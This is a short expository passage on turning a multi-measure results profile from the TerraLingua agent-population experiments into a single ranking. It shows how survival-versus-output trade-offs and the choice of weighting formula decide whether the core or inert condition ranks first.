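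Decisions often need a single ranking as well as a profile of separate measures. The TerraLingua results show that a profile can rule out some conditions without a ranking. The core condition beats the no-motivation, long-memory and abundance conditions on both survival and output per agent, so anyone who cares only about those two measures can discard the other three conditions. The remaining conditions, core, creative and inert, trade survival against output. Inert populations lasted 35% longer than core ones, while core agents wrote 61% more than inert ones. Creative agents wrote the most but died out quickly.

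A team with money to continue only one of the three has to weigh survival against output. Multiplying the two numbers ranks core first. If the team gives survival more weight by squaring the survival time before multiplying, inert ranks first. The data can't determine which formula is right, because that depends on what the team wants the population for. If the team publishes both the profile and its formula, people who want something else can apply their own weights.
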